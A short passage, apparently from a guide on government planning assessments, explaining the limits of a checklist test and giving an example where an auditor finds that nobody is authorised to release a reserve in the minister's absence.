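The test catches the faults that are easiest to miss in one's own assessment, but it can't show that the scores are right. A clever official could write an assessment that passes and still reaches a foolish conclusion. The planners give their assessment to an auditor from the health ministry, who answers "yes" to every question except the sixth, because only the minister can release the reserve and nobody has decided who may do it when the minister is abroad.
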